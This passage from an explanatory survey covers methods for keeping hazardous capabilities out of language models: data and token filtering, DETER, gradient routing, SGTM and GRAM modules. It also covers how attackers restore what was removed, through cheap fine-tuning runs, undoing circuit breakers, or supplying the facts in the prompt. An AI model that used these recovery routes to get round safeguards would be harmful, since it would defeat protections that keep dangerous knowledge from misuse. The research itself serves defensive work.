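The keyword list takes little computing to apply but is crude. In one test it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it caught were irrelevant. The second stage returns many of the harmless ones to the training data, but it may also let some relevant ones through. Debloating tools involved a similar tradeoff between cutting too much and too little. Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model.

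O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate phase with more scientific text. For one filtered model, they removed every document that the keyword list caught. For another, they filtered with the list alone in the main phase and with both stages of the filter in the final phase. Random guessing would score 25% on each test in the table.

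| Model | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | Proxy questions, multiple choice | Proxy questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Both stages in final phase | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The researchers asked the proxy questions in two ways because a model can score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the answer choices alone. In the second format, the model sees no list of options, and the researchers check which of the four answers it gives the highest probability.

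The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, and somewhat better when they could compare the options, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. Filtering hardly changed their general knowledge. However, even the unfiltered model answered only 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so the filter had fairly little knowledge to keep out.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers, one of those safeguards, but didn't change the filtered models' proxy scores. A shop that fine-tunes a filtered assistant on customer questions is therefore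 less likely to restore the missing knowledge by accident than one that fine-tunes an unlearned assistant.

Filtering and circuit breakers worked better together than separately, partly because a filtered model can still use hazardous facts that someone puts in the prompt. Teaching the model falsehoods did not help. The researchers had another language model rewrite the papers with incorrect content and added the rewritten versions to the final phase of training, which often raised the filtered models' proxy scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

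### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They built a filter that works on individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

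Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy for a dangerous capability, and biology was the closest subject they wanted to keep. A document filter marked 18% of their documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Of all the documents, 77% contained at least one medical token. They tried two kinds of token filtering. In loss masking, the model reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

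The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Asked about bone cysts, one filtered model called them a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

For the largest model, removing tokens caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine. Rathi and Radford calculate this as:

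slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering caused a smaller slowdown, about 30-fold.

These factors are large partly because loss falls slowly as computing increases. Researchers often describe the relationship with a power law:

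L = kC^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and k and α are constants. If α is 0.05, cutting the computing by a factor of 7,000 multiplies the loss by 7,000^0.05, or about 1.56. A loss on medical text only 56% higher would therefore count as a 7,000-fold slowdown.

The slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones as they grew. Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training. Labelling errors also weakened the filter considerably. A developer with an inaccurate classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but the extra cuts somewhat reduce performance on everything else.

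An attacker does not have to make up the whole 7,000-fold difference, because a finished model has already learned grammar, general knowledge and some biology. Rathi and Radford separately measured how much training recovery takes, by training each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many training tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. The ratio was three for loss masking and only 1.5 for document filtering. Document filtering's advantage over unlearning was thus much smaller than the results from O'Brien and colleagues might suggest.

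### Whether an ignorant model can recognise harm

Dearnaley's objection to narrow models, that a model has to understand manipulation to notice it, also applies to filtered models. Experiments with abusive language support it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing but were better at detecting toxicity. Up to a point, they were also easier to correct. When the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained on none.

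Li and colleagues explain this through superposition. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i

Here v is a feature's direction, with length 1, so an entanglement of 0 means the feature overlaps with no other. In small networks with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was much more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added more examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. If toxicity is rare in a model's training data, steering the model away from it may therefore disturb unrelated abilities, much as deleting the malware direction damaged the two-neuron shop assistant.

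Other work on pretraining also favours adding text over just removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered the data, rewrote harmful web text to put it in context, added examples of refusals and tagged unsafe content. Together, these steps cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour more than filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI.

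Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without a notable rise in refusals of ordinary ones. But the model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. So a developer can still train a model to refuse questions on a subject it never learned, but in this experiment the result depended heavily on the filtering method.

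They suggest that a model without medical training only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. This distinction doesn't help with toxicity, because abusive remarks consist mostly of ordinary words. Results from classifiers built on the models' activations fit this explanation. Those built on filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as those built on unfiltered models, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore be able to refuse a whole subject but unable to refuse one branch of it while allowing another.

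O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, but fails on general tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but they note some exceptions for knowledge, since filtering has done little against some niche scientific topics and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective.

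They also leave open whether filtering can separate closely related capabilities, such as attacking and defending computers. To exclude malware, the developer of a shop's assistant could filter out all text about programming, since the assistant doesn't need it. The developer of a programming assistant would have to separate malware from all the legitimate code that resembles it.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

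A filtered model can still learn some medicine from the documents that remain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to counteract this by also training against the subject. The researchers first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. This is the forget half of gradient difference, but the ordinary steps in between prevented most of the damage to other abilities.

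Glarou and Jaggi attacked their models by training them on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
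| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, recovery took about 20 times the resources with DETER as with document filtering alone. DETER also raised the model's loss on biology questions by 0.59 over the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for document filtering, 1.01 for token filtering and 1.13 for RMU. But DETER's damage was concentrated in medicine, where the loss on exam-style questions rose by 4.09.

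None of the methods stopped the attack. Even the 2.09 million tokens needed against DETER were only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, the token-filtered and DETER models were about equally good at medical questions by the end, although DETER had resisted the attack much longer on medical papers.

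In one of their side experiments, a model's initial score was again a poor guide to how easily an attacker could restore what had been suppressed. Training software keeps running averages of past adjustments to the weights. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing these averages between the ordinary and suppressing steps raised the loss on medical papers by 13.83, compared with 0.75 when the averages were separate. Yet an attacker needed slightly less training to restore the model with shared averages.

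### A recovery for less than 80 dollars

Biologists use protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from eight million to three billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. As with medicine, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

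The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Recovery took the most computation for the largest model, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). That takes 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, and costs 47 to 79 dollars. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations took at most 7.1 exaFLOPs.

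Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that attacking the Deep Ignorance models with one run of 10,000 steps takes about ten hours on a similar processor and costs around 50 dollars. They treat such a run as enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues don't describe it that way, but they concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little money.

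O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the attacker's main expense. Creating the WMDP papers and tests cost over 200,000 dollars, and they think a good collection of training material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimates. They consider this reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, but warn that it may not be elsewhere.

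### Why the recovery figures differ

The number of tokens in these attacks varies by a factor of more than 10,000. The first row below gives the length of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. The other rows give how much training a filtered model needed to match its unfiltered counterpart.

| Experiment | Parameters | What the attacker tries to restore | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
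|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | answers to biology proxy questions | 305 million | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 1.03 billion | prediction of medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 1.03 billion | prediction of medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | prediction of viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion | up to 0.4% |

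The first two rows differ sharply, even though both models had only document filtering. The recovery target probably explains much of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and usual phrasing, which takes little text, but to answer questions it has to learn particular facts. The extended attack on DETER also suggests that the target matters, because DETER's lead over token filtering disappeared on medical questions.

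How much an attacker has to teach a filtered model also depends on how much the unfiltered model learned. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was trained on about 20 billion tokens, so it probably learned little medicine, and a filtered model of the same size needed to learn little to match it. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was almost seven times as large and was trained on 27 times as many tokens.

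The researchers also differed in how much they tuned their attacks. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, searched for the training settings that restored each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate for all their fine-tuning attacks and acknowledge that a different attack might work better. Filtering may therefore resist a skilled attacker for fewer than the 10,000 steps they report.

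The protein models needed by far the most tokens, perhaps because the missing domain had less in common with the remaining data. Medical papers, by contrast, are written in the same English as the rest of a language model's training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out some virus families mostly affected predictions for those families, which suggests that their models could learn little about one family from the sequences of others.

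The differences look much smaller when measured in computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 305-million-token attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 13 exaFLOPs, close to the 14 to 24 for the attack on the largest protein model. Both attacks are cheap to run on rented hardware. Their costs differ more in the data, because an attacker can download most of the protein data but may have to pay experts to assemble the data for the other attack.

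### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Rathi and Radford found that as filtered models got larger, attackers needed a smaller share of the pretraining compute to restore the missing capability. RMU, an unlearning method, weakened even faster with size, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew. Maiwald and colleagues found instead that the share rose with size in their protein models.

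Part of this disagreement arises because the groups divided the computing needed for recovery by pretraining totals that grew at different rates. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, as developers usually do, so the total rose steeply with model size. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering, for example, the computing needed for recovery rose about sevenfold between the smallest and largest models, because each training token takes more computing in a larger model. But the computing used for pretraining rose more than 80-fold, so the attacker's share fell sharply.

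This doesn't settle the question, because the number of tokens an attacker needed also fell in one case and rose in another. For document filtering in medicine, it fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. In the protein models, it at least doubled between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but the measurements are too coarse to show whether it rose further between 650 million and three billion.

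Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. Their larger models did learn faster, but filtering had set them back further, so they needed more tokens to recover. With medical text, larger models may instead need fewer. DETER is an exception among the medical results, since the number of tokens needed to undo it rose more than fivefold with model size.

These models have at most seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones, so predicting how filtering would work in the largest models is a long extrapolation. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, and filtering would then start to become less effective as models grow. The protein results are more hopeful for defenders, because they suggest that the effort of recovering a filtered skill might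 become a real obstacle in much larger models.

### What removal means once it has a price

Filtering almost automatically counts as removal, because the model never learns the capability, except from data the filter missed. DETER goes further: its largest model needed about 20 times as much training to acquire the capability as a model simply trained without the medical documents. Even so, teaching either model the missing subject takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the model has already learned so much else.

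Deleted software is also easy to put back for anyone who controls the machine. Uninstalling Sieve protects a mail server because an outside attacker can't reinstall it, but someone with their own copy of Dovecot can. Similarly, people who can only send prompts can't retrain a filtered model, but anyone with the weights and suitable data can. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard in an open-weight model, so developers can only hope to make it laborious.

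Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and train the missing material back into a copy for trusted users, which would be cheaper than pretraining two models. An attacker who has the weights and the material can retrain the model just as cheaply. The computing for either the protein attack or the Deep Ignorance attack costs less than 100 dollars, so the main protection for an open-weight filtered model is the difficulty of obtaining the missing data.

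## Models built with removable parts

Developers normally can't uninstall a capability from a language model the way an administrator uninstalls Sieve, because pretraining doesn't put it in a separate package. Some groups have therefore tried to build models with a removable part. They choose part of the network before training, steer what the model learns about one subject into that part, and delete it afterwards. Data filtering produces one model with the same gaps for every user, whereas a removable part would also let the developer give a vetted laboratory the full model and everyone else a version with the part deleted.

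### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, any piece of text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting each kind of text change only certain weights. (Alex Cloud later worked on subliminal learning too.) In its simplest form, the rule for one weight is:

change in weight = −η · m · g

Here g is the gradient, η is the size of the training step, and m is a mask that the developer sets for each combination of weight and text. If η is 0.01 and g is 2, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48 when m is 1 and stays at 0.50 when m is 0. The mask limits only what the model learns from the text, and the model still uses all its weights to predict that text.

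Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a single word. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and, whenever the next word was "California", let the learning signal through only one of the numbers that pass between the middle layers. After training, that number was closely associated with "California". It was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted the learning signal for those words, so related knowledge had apparently collected in the same place.

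Cloud and colleagues then tried deleting a subject from a small model. They added spare neurons to the model and trained it on children's stories, steering what it learned from stories about forests and trees towards those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and repaired the model with a little training on other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data resisted relearning better than their method did. When some labels were missing, their method produced more forgetting than filtering, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

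Deletion was less precise in a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the target neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on the WMDP biology papers and 1.9 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two of the biology papers to see how much of the lost ability would return. Afterward, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above on biology papers. Most of the lasting damage was therefore in biology, but the model had clearly used the deleted neurons for other text too.

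### Reserving part of every layer

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia. The method has three steps:

1. Before training, reserve a small part of every layer for biology. Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words.
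2. During training, treat each article according to its label, as in the table below.
3. After training, set all the reserved weights to zero.

| Article | Weights that help to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as biology | all | reserved only |
| labelled as other subjects | all except reserved | all except reserved |
| unlabelled | all | all |

The training described in the second row teaches the model to work without the reserved part, so deleting that part harms the model less. Only 10% of the non-biology articles were used this way. The rest went into the unlabelled group, where any biology they contained could change any weight.

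The 2024 version masked the signals that travel backwards through the network during training. This disturbed the learning of other weights and still let some forget-domain text change weights outside the target area. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also dropped those labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment. The researchers attacked each model by training it on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did. The table also gives each method's compute penalty, which is how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

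| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery | Penalty, general knowledge | Penalty, related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | not reported | not reported |
| Weak filter | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 6% | 38% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models spent the time saved on biology reading more about everything else.

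Undoing SGTM took seven times as much text as undoing RMU, and about as much as teaching biology to a model trained on almost none. By that comparison, SGTM removed the model's knowledge of biology. The attacker used 92 million tokens, equal to about two thirds of the biology in the training data, which is a far larger share than attackers needed in the experiments on medical text.

A model that is worse at everything might also relearn slowly. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues stopped the filtered models' training early, so that they were no better than the SGTM model at general knowledge, and repeated the attack. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still there and easy to recover.

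SGTM was less successful at producing a removable part worth keeping. Even before the deletion, the model was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 15% of the computing, a penalty of 85%. A laboratory that received the complete model would have gained little. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the reserved part and let biology articles change some shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. But the penalty after deletion was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering, so the model retained more biology than a filtered one.

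### Where mislabelled text ends up

If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it like any other article. With SGTM, much of what the model learns from a missed article still ends up in the reserved part, although nothing forces it to go there.

Shilov and colleagues measured this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the shared weights. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

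Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The reserved part first learns to recognise and predict biology from labelled articles. It can then predict much of an unlabelled biology article, which leaves less error for the shared weights to correct. If the next word is "mitochondria" and the reserved part has raised its probability to 90%, the gradient on the word's raw score is the probability minus one, or −0.1. Without the reserved part, the probability might be 10% and the gradient −0.9, which would push the shared weights nine times as hard towards learning the word.

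Absorption depends on the reserved part helping to predict the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that sends each text through only one of several separate modules. It sent unlabelled forest stories through the general module alone. That module learned about forests, so deleting the forest module did not remove the knowledge.

Measurements on the bilingual model partly support this explanation. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights, relative to their size, much more than English text did. But it changed the shared weights almost as much as English did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

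Absorption would be valuable in practice because real filters miss things. But these experiments removed labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss articles unlike the ones it catches, and the reserved part may be less able to predict those. The Wikipedia experiment is a better guide because its labels came from a real classifier, so its unlabelled articles contained whatever biology the classifier had missed.

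### Modules with switches

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. The output of the layer's neurons is:

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the core, the large block of neurons that an ordinary model would have, and its switch m₁ is always 1. The other E's are the modules, and each has a switch that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Suppose the core contributes 0.6 to one number in the output, the virology module 0.3 and the cybersecurity module −0.2. With both modules on, the result is 0.7. With only virology on, it is 0.9, and with both off, it is 0.6.

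Three settings control the training:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that the shared weights learn from a batch of restricted text. The matching module always learns from it.
- Core robustness is the probability that a batch of general text also switches on and trains a random module, so that the model gets used to working with modules on or off.
- The auxiliary factor sets how often the model sees each restricted subject, relative to the subject's share of the data.

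In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They set auxiliary spread to 0.5, core robustness to 0.2, and the auxiliary factor to 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other subjects.

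The model's score is its compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means the model matches an ordinary model trained on everything.

| Test text | Only the virology module on | All four modules on |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Virology | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 |
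| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 |

Switching off the Lisp module removed nearly everything the model had learned about Lisp, but switching off the cybersecurity module lowered the score by only about a fifth. With the virology module off, the virology score would be about 0.69, based on the published averages.

The differences come mostly from what the model learns from the rest of the data. General code and scientific papers help a lot in predicting computer security papers, but little in predicting Lisp. Roland and colleagues also trained a filtered model and then used LoRA to add each subject in its own small set of extra weights. With only the virology weights switched on, that model scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, although its shared weights had never been trained on the labelled cybersecurity papers. The shop that wants an assistant that can't write malware would therefore gain little by deleting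 a cybersecurity module if the shared weights had been trained on plenty of ordinary code.

The researchers compared five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. GRAM produced all five in one training run, with a fifth of the computing that filtering needed for its five runs. The four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations, so the saving could be larger. The LoRA approach used as little computing as GRAM and removed slightly more capability, but it worked less well when its additions were combined. With all four on, its score on general text fell to 0.76, compared with 0.90 for GRAM.

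### Getting a deleted subject back

Roland and colleagues tested recovery by training each model on about 0.5 million tokens from a deleted subject for up to 200 passes and keeping the best result. The scores in the table are averages across subjects and versions of the model. Maximum entropy is the only unlearning method in the table.

| Method | After removal | After the recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
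| Filtering | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Filtering, then LoRA | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GRAM | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Maximum entropy had the lowest score before the attack and by far the highest after it. Other unlearning methods have shown the same pattern. GRAM's scores stayed close to filtering's, but the attack recovered almost twice as much capability from GRAM.

In a separate test with a model half the size, Roland and colleagues hid half the labels. Filtering then left a score of 0.85 on the restricted subjects, while GRAM left 0.60, presumably because of absorption. The recovery attempt didn't change filtering's score but raised GRAM's to 0.76, which was still lower than filtering's but reduced GRAM's lead by more than half.

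The attacker in these tests had only about 1.3% of the text on each subject that the model had originally seen. Attackers used hundreds of times as much text against the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover part of the capability even from filtered models.

The small budget also makes the results on larger models harder to interpret. The researchers trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to five billion parameters, each with only the virology module on at the end. The average score on the three deleted subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest. After the recovery attempt, the average was 1.09 in the smallest model and 0.45 in the largest. Filtered models showed almost the same trend.

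But larger models trained on more text, while the attacker's 0.5 million tokens stayed the same. That was about a fifth of the original text on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the apparent gain in resistance must come from this shrinking share, so these figures don't show whether larger models are harder to restore. The scores are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms.

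### How a module differs from a package

Developers can delete a module without searching for the right weights, because they decided in advance where those weights would be. But deleting the module doesn't remove what the model stored about the subject in its shared weights. In the 800-million-parameter model, half the batches of restricted text changed the shared weights too.

Roland and colleagues varied this setting in small models trained on children's stories. When restricted topics never changed the shared weights, the average score on deleted topics was 0.69, rising to 0.78 after a recovery attempt. When they always changed them, the scores were 0.89 and 0.97, so deletion did very little. But sharing also improved the model on the topics it was meant to keep, raising their scores from 0.88 to 1.04. As with SGTM, developers have to choose between a good module and a thorough deletion.

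Giving every subject a fully separate network would avoid the choice, but DEMix's results are discouraging. On the same stories, it scored 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Each of its modules had to learn basic English again from a small share of the stories. Software packages share libraries for a similar reason, but the text-handling library that Sieve uses does not gradually gain the ability to filter mail.

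The developer also has to name the subjects before pretraining. An administrator can decide to uninstall Sieve years after setting up the server, but a GRAM model has no module for an ability that nobody listed. Listing more subjects helps somewhat. The modules still worked with 20 story topics instead of four, although deletion became slightly less thorough. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse masks to isolate many individual facts. Roland and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which isolates a handful of broad subjects.

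If a company runs the model itself, ordinary software outside the model switches the modules on and off, so no prompt can turn one on. But anyone who holds the complete weights can turn on any module. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the restricted modules before publishing a model, so that an attacker would have to retrain it to recover what was removed.

Nobody has yet tried these methods on a working assistant. The experiments measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could carry out an attack, and they did not include jailbreaks. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic's general-audience description of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says the company has not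 used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Networks with most of their connections missing

Another approach might make abilities separable without a list of subjects. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A network with so few connections is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

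Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text. The model could still do a task when they froze everything outside that task's circuit, but did it badly when they deleted the circuit. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss.

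A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights in ordinary models. These explanations are closer to the mail administrator's readable list of parts.

The parts still aren't exclusive to one task. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine, so deleting those components would also disturb whatever the other 32 connections do. Gao and colleagues were trying to explain how the model does its tasks rather than to remove abilities, so their results don't show how quickly retraining would restore a deleted circuit. Closing a quotation is also a much simpler skill than writing malware. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers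 think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

A readable circuit can help an attacker too. One of the sparse models had the task of closing a list with the right number of brackets. Gao and colleagues found that it measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

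## Capabilities that return through general skill or supplied information

Suppose the shop's developer removed everything about malware from the assistant's weights. The assistant could still read, reason and write ordinary code. Attackers on ordinary programs could often make up for deleted code by chaining gadgets, and a language model gives them far more to work with, because it can use facts from a prompt or apply general skills to new purposes. Neither requires changing the weights, so tests of relearning do not detect either.

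### Reading the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered biology models could use information they were given. They had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the filtered subject. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The models answered the questions "closed-book" and then "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

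The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still read a paragraph and pick out the answer. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had named this effect "ununlearning" in 2024, arguing that even a perfect unlearning method cannot stop a model from using forbidden knowledge that reappears in its prompt.

Circuit breakers partly closed this gap. Filtered models that also had circuit breakers resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breakers scramble the model's activations, so it matters less whether a fact comes from the weights or the prompt. When the prompt contained 16 sample questions with their answers, circuit breakers held up better than filtering alone, and the combination resisted well.

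No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning quickly removes circuit breakers, and the abstract provides the facts that the filter had kept out of the training data.

It is less clear how much an attacker gains from this. An attacker who has the right abstract can read it themselves, and the questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had read it. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the attacker can search for the information, the model probably adds little to the search. That argument is good for a single fact but weaker for an AI agent that could find several hundred papers, compare their methods and notice where they disagree. The open-book test did not cover that kind of work.

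A company that runs the model itself can also inspect the prompts and search tools through which the missing information would have to arrive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. This would give a vetted laboratory much of what a removable module offers, without a special training method.

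### Working out what nobody wrote down

A filter removes documents that state a fact, but other documents may still imply it. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested in 2024 whether models can put such hints together. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The city was Paris, which is about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid. No single distance identifies Paris, but it is the only large city that fits all three.

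The model could then identify the unknown city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. In other experiments, models trained only on single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could describe the function.

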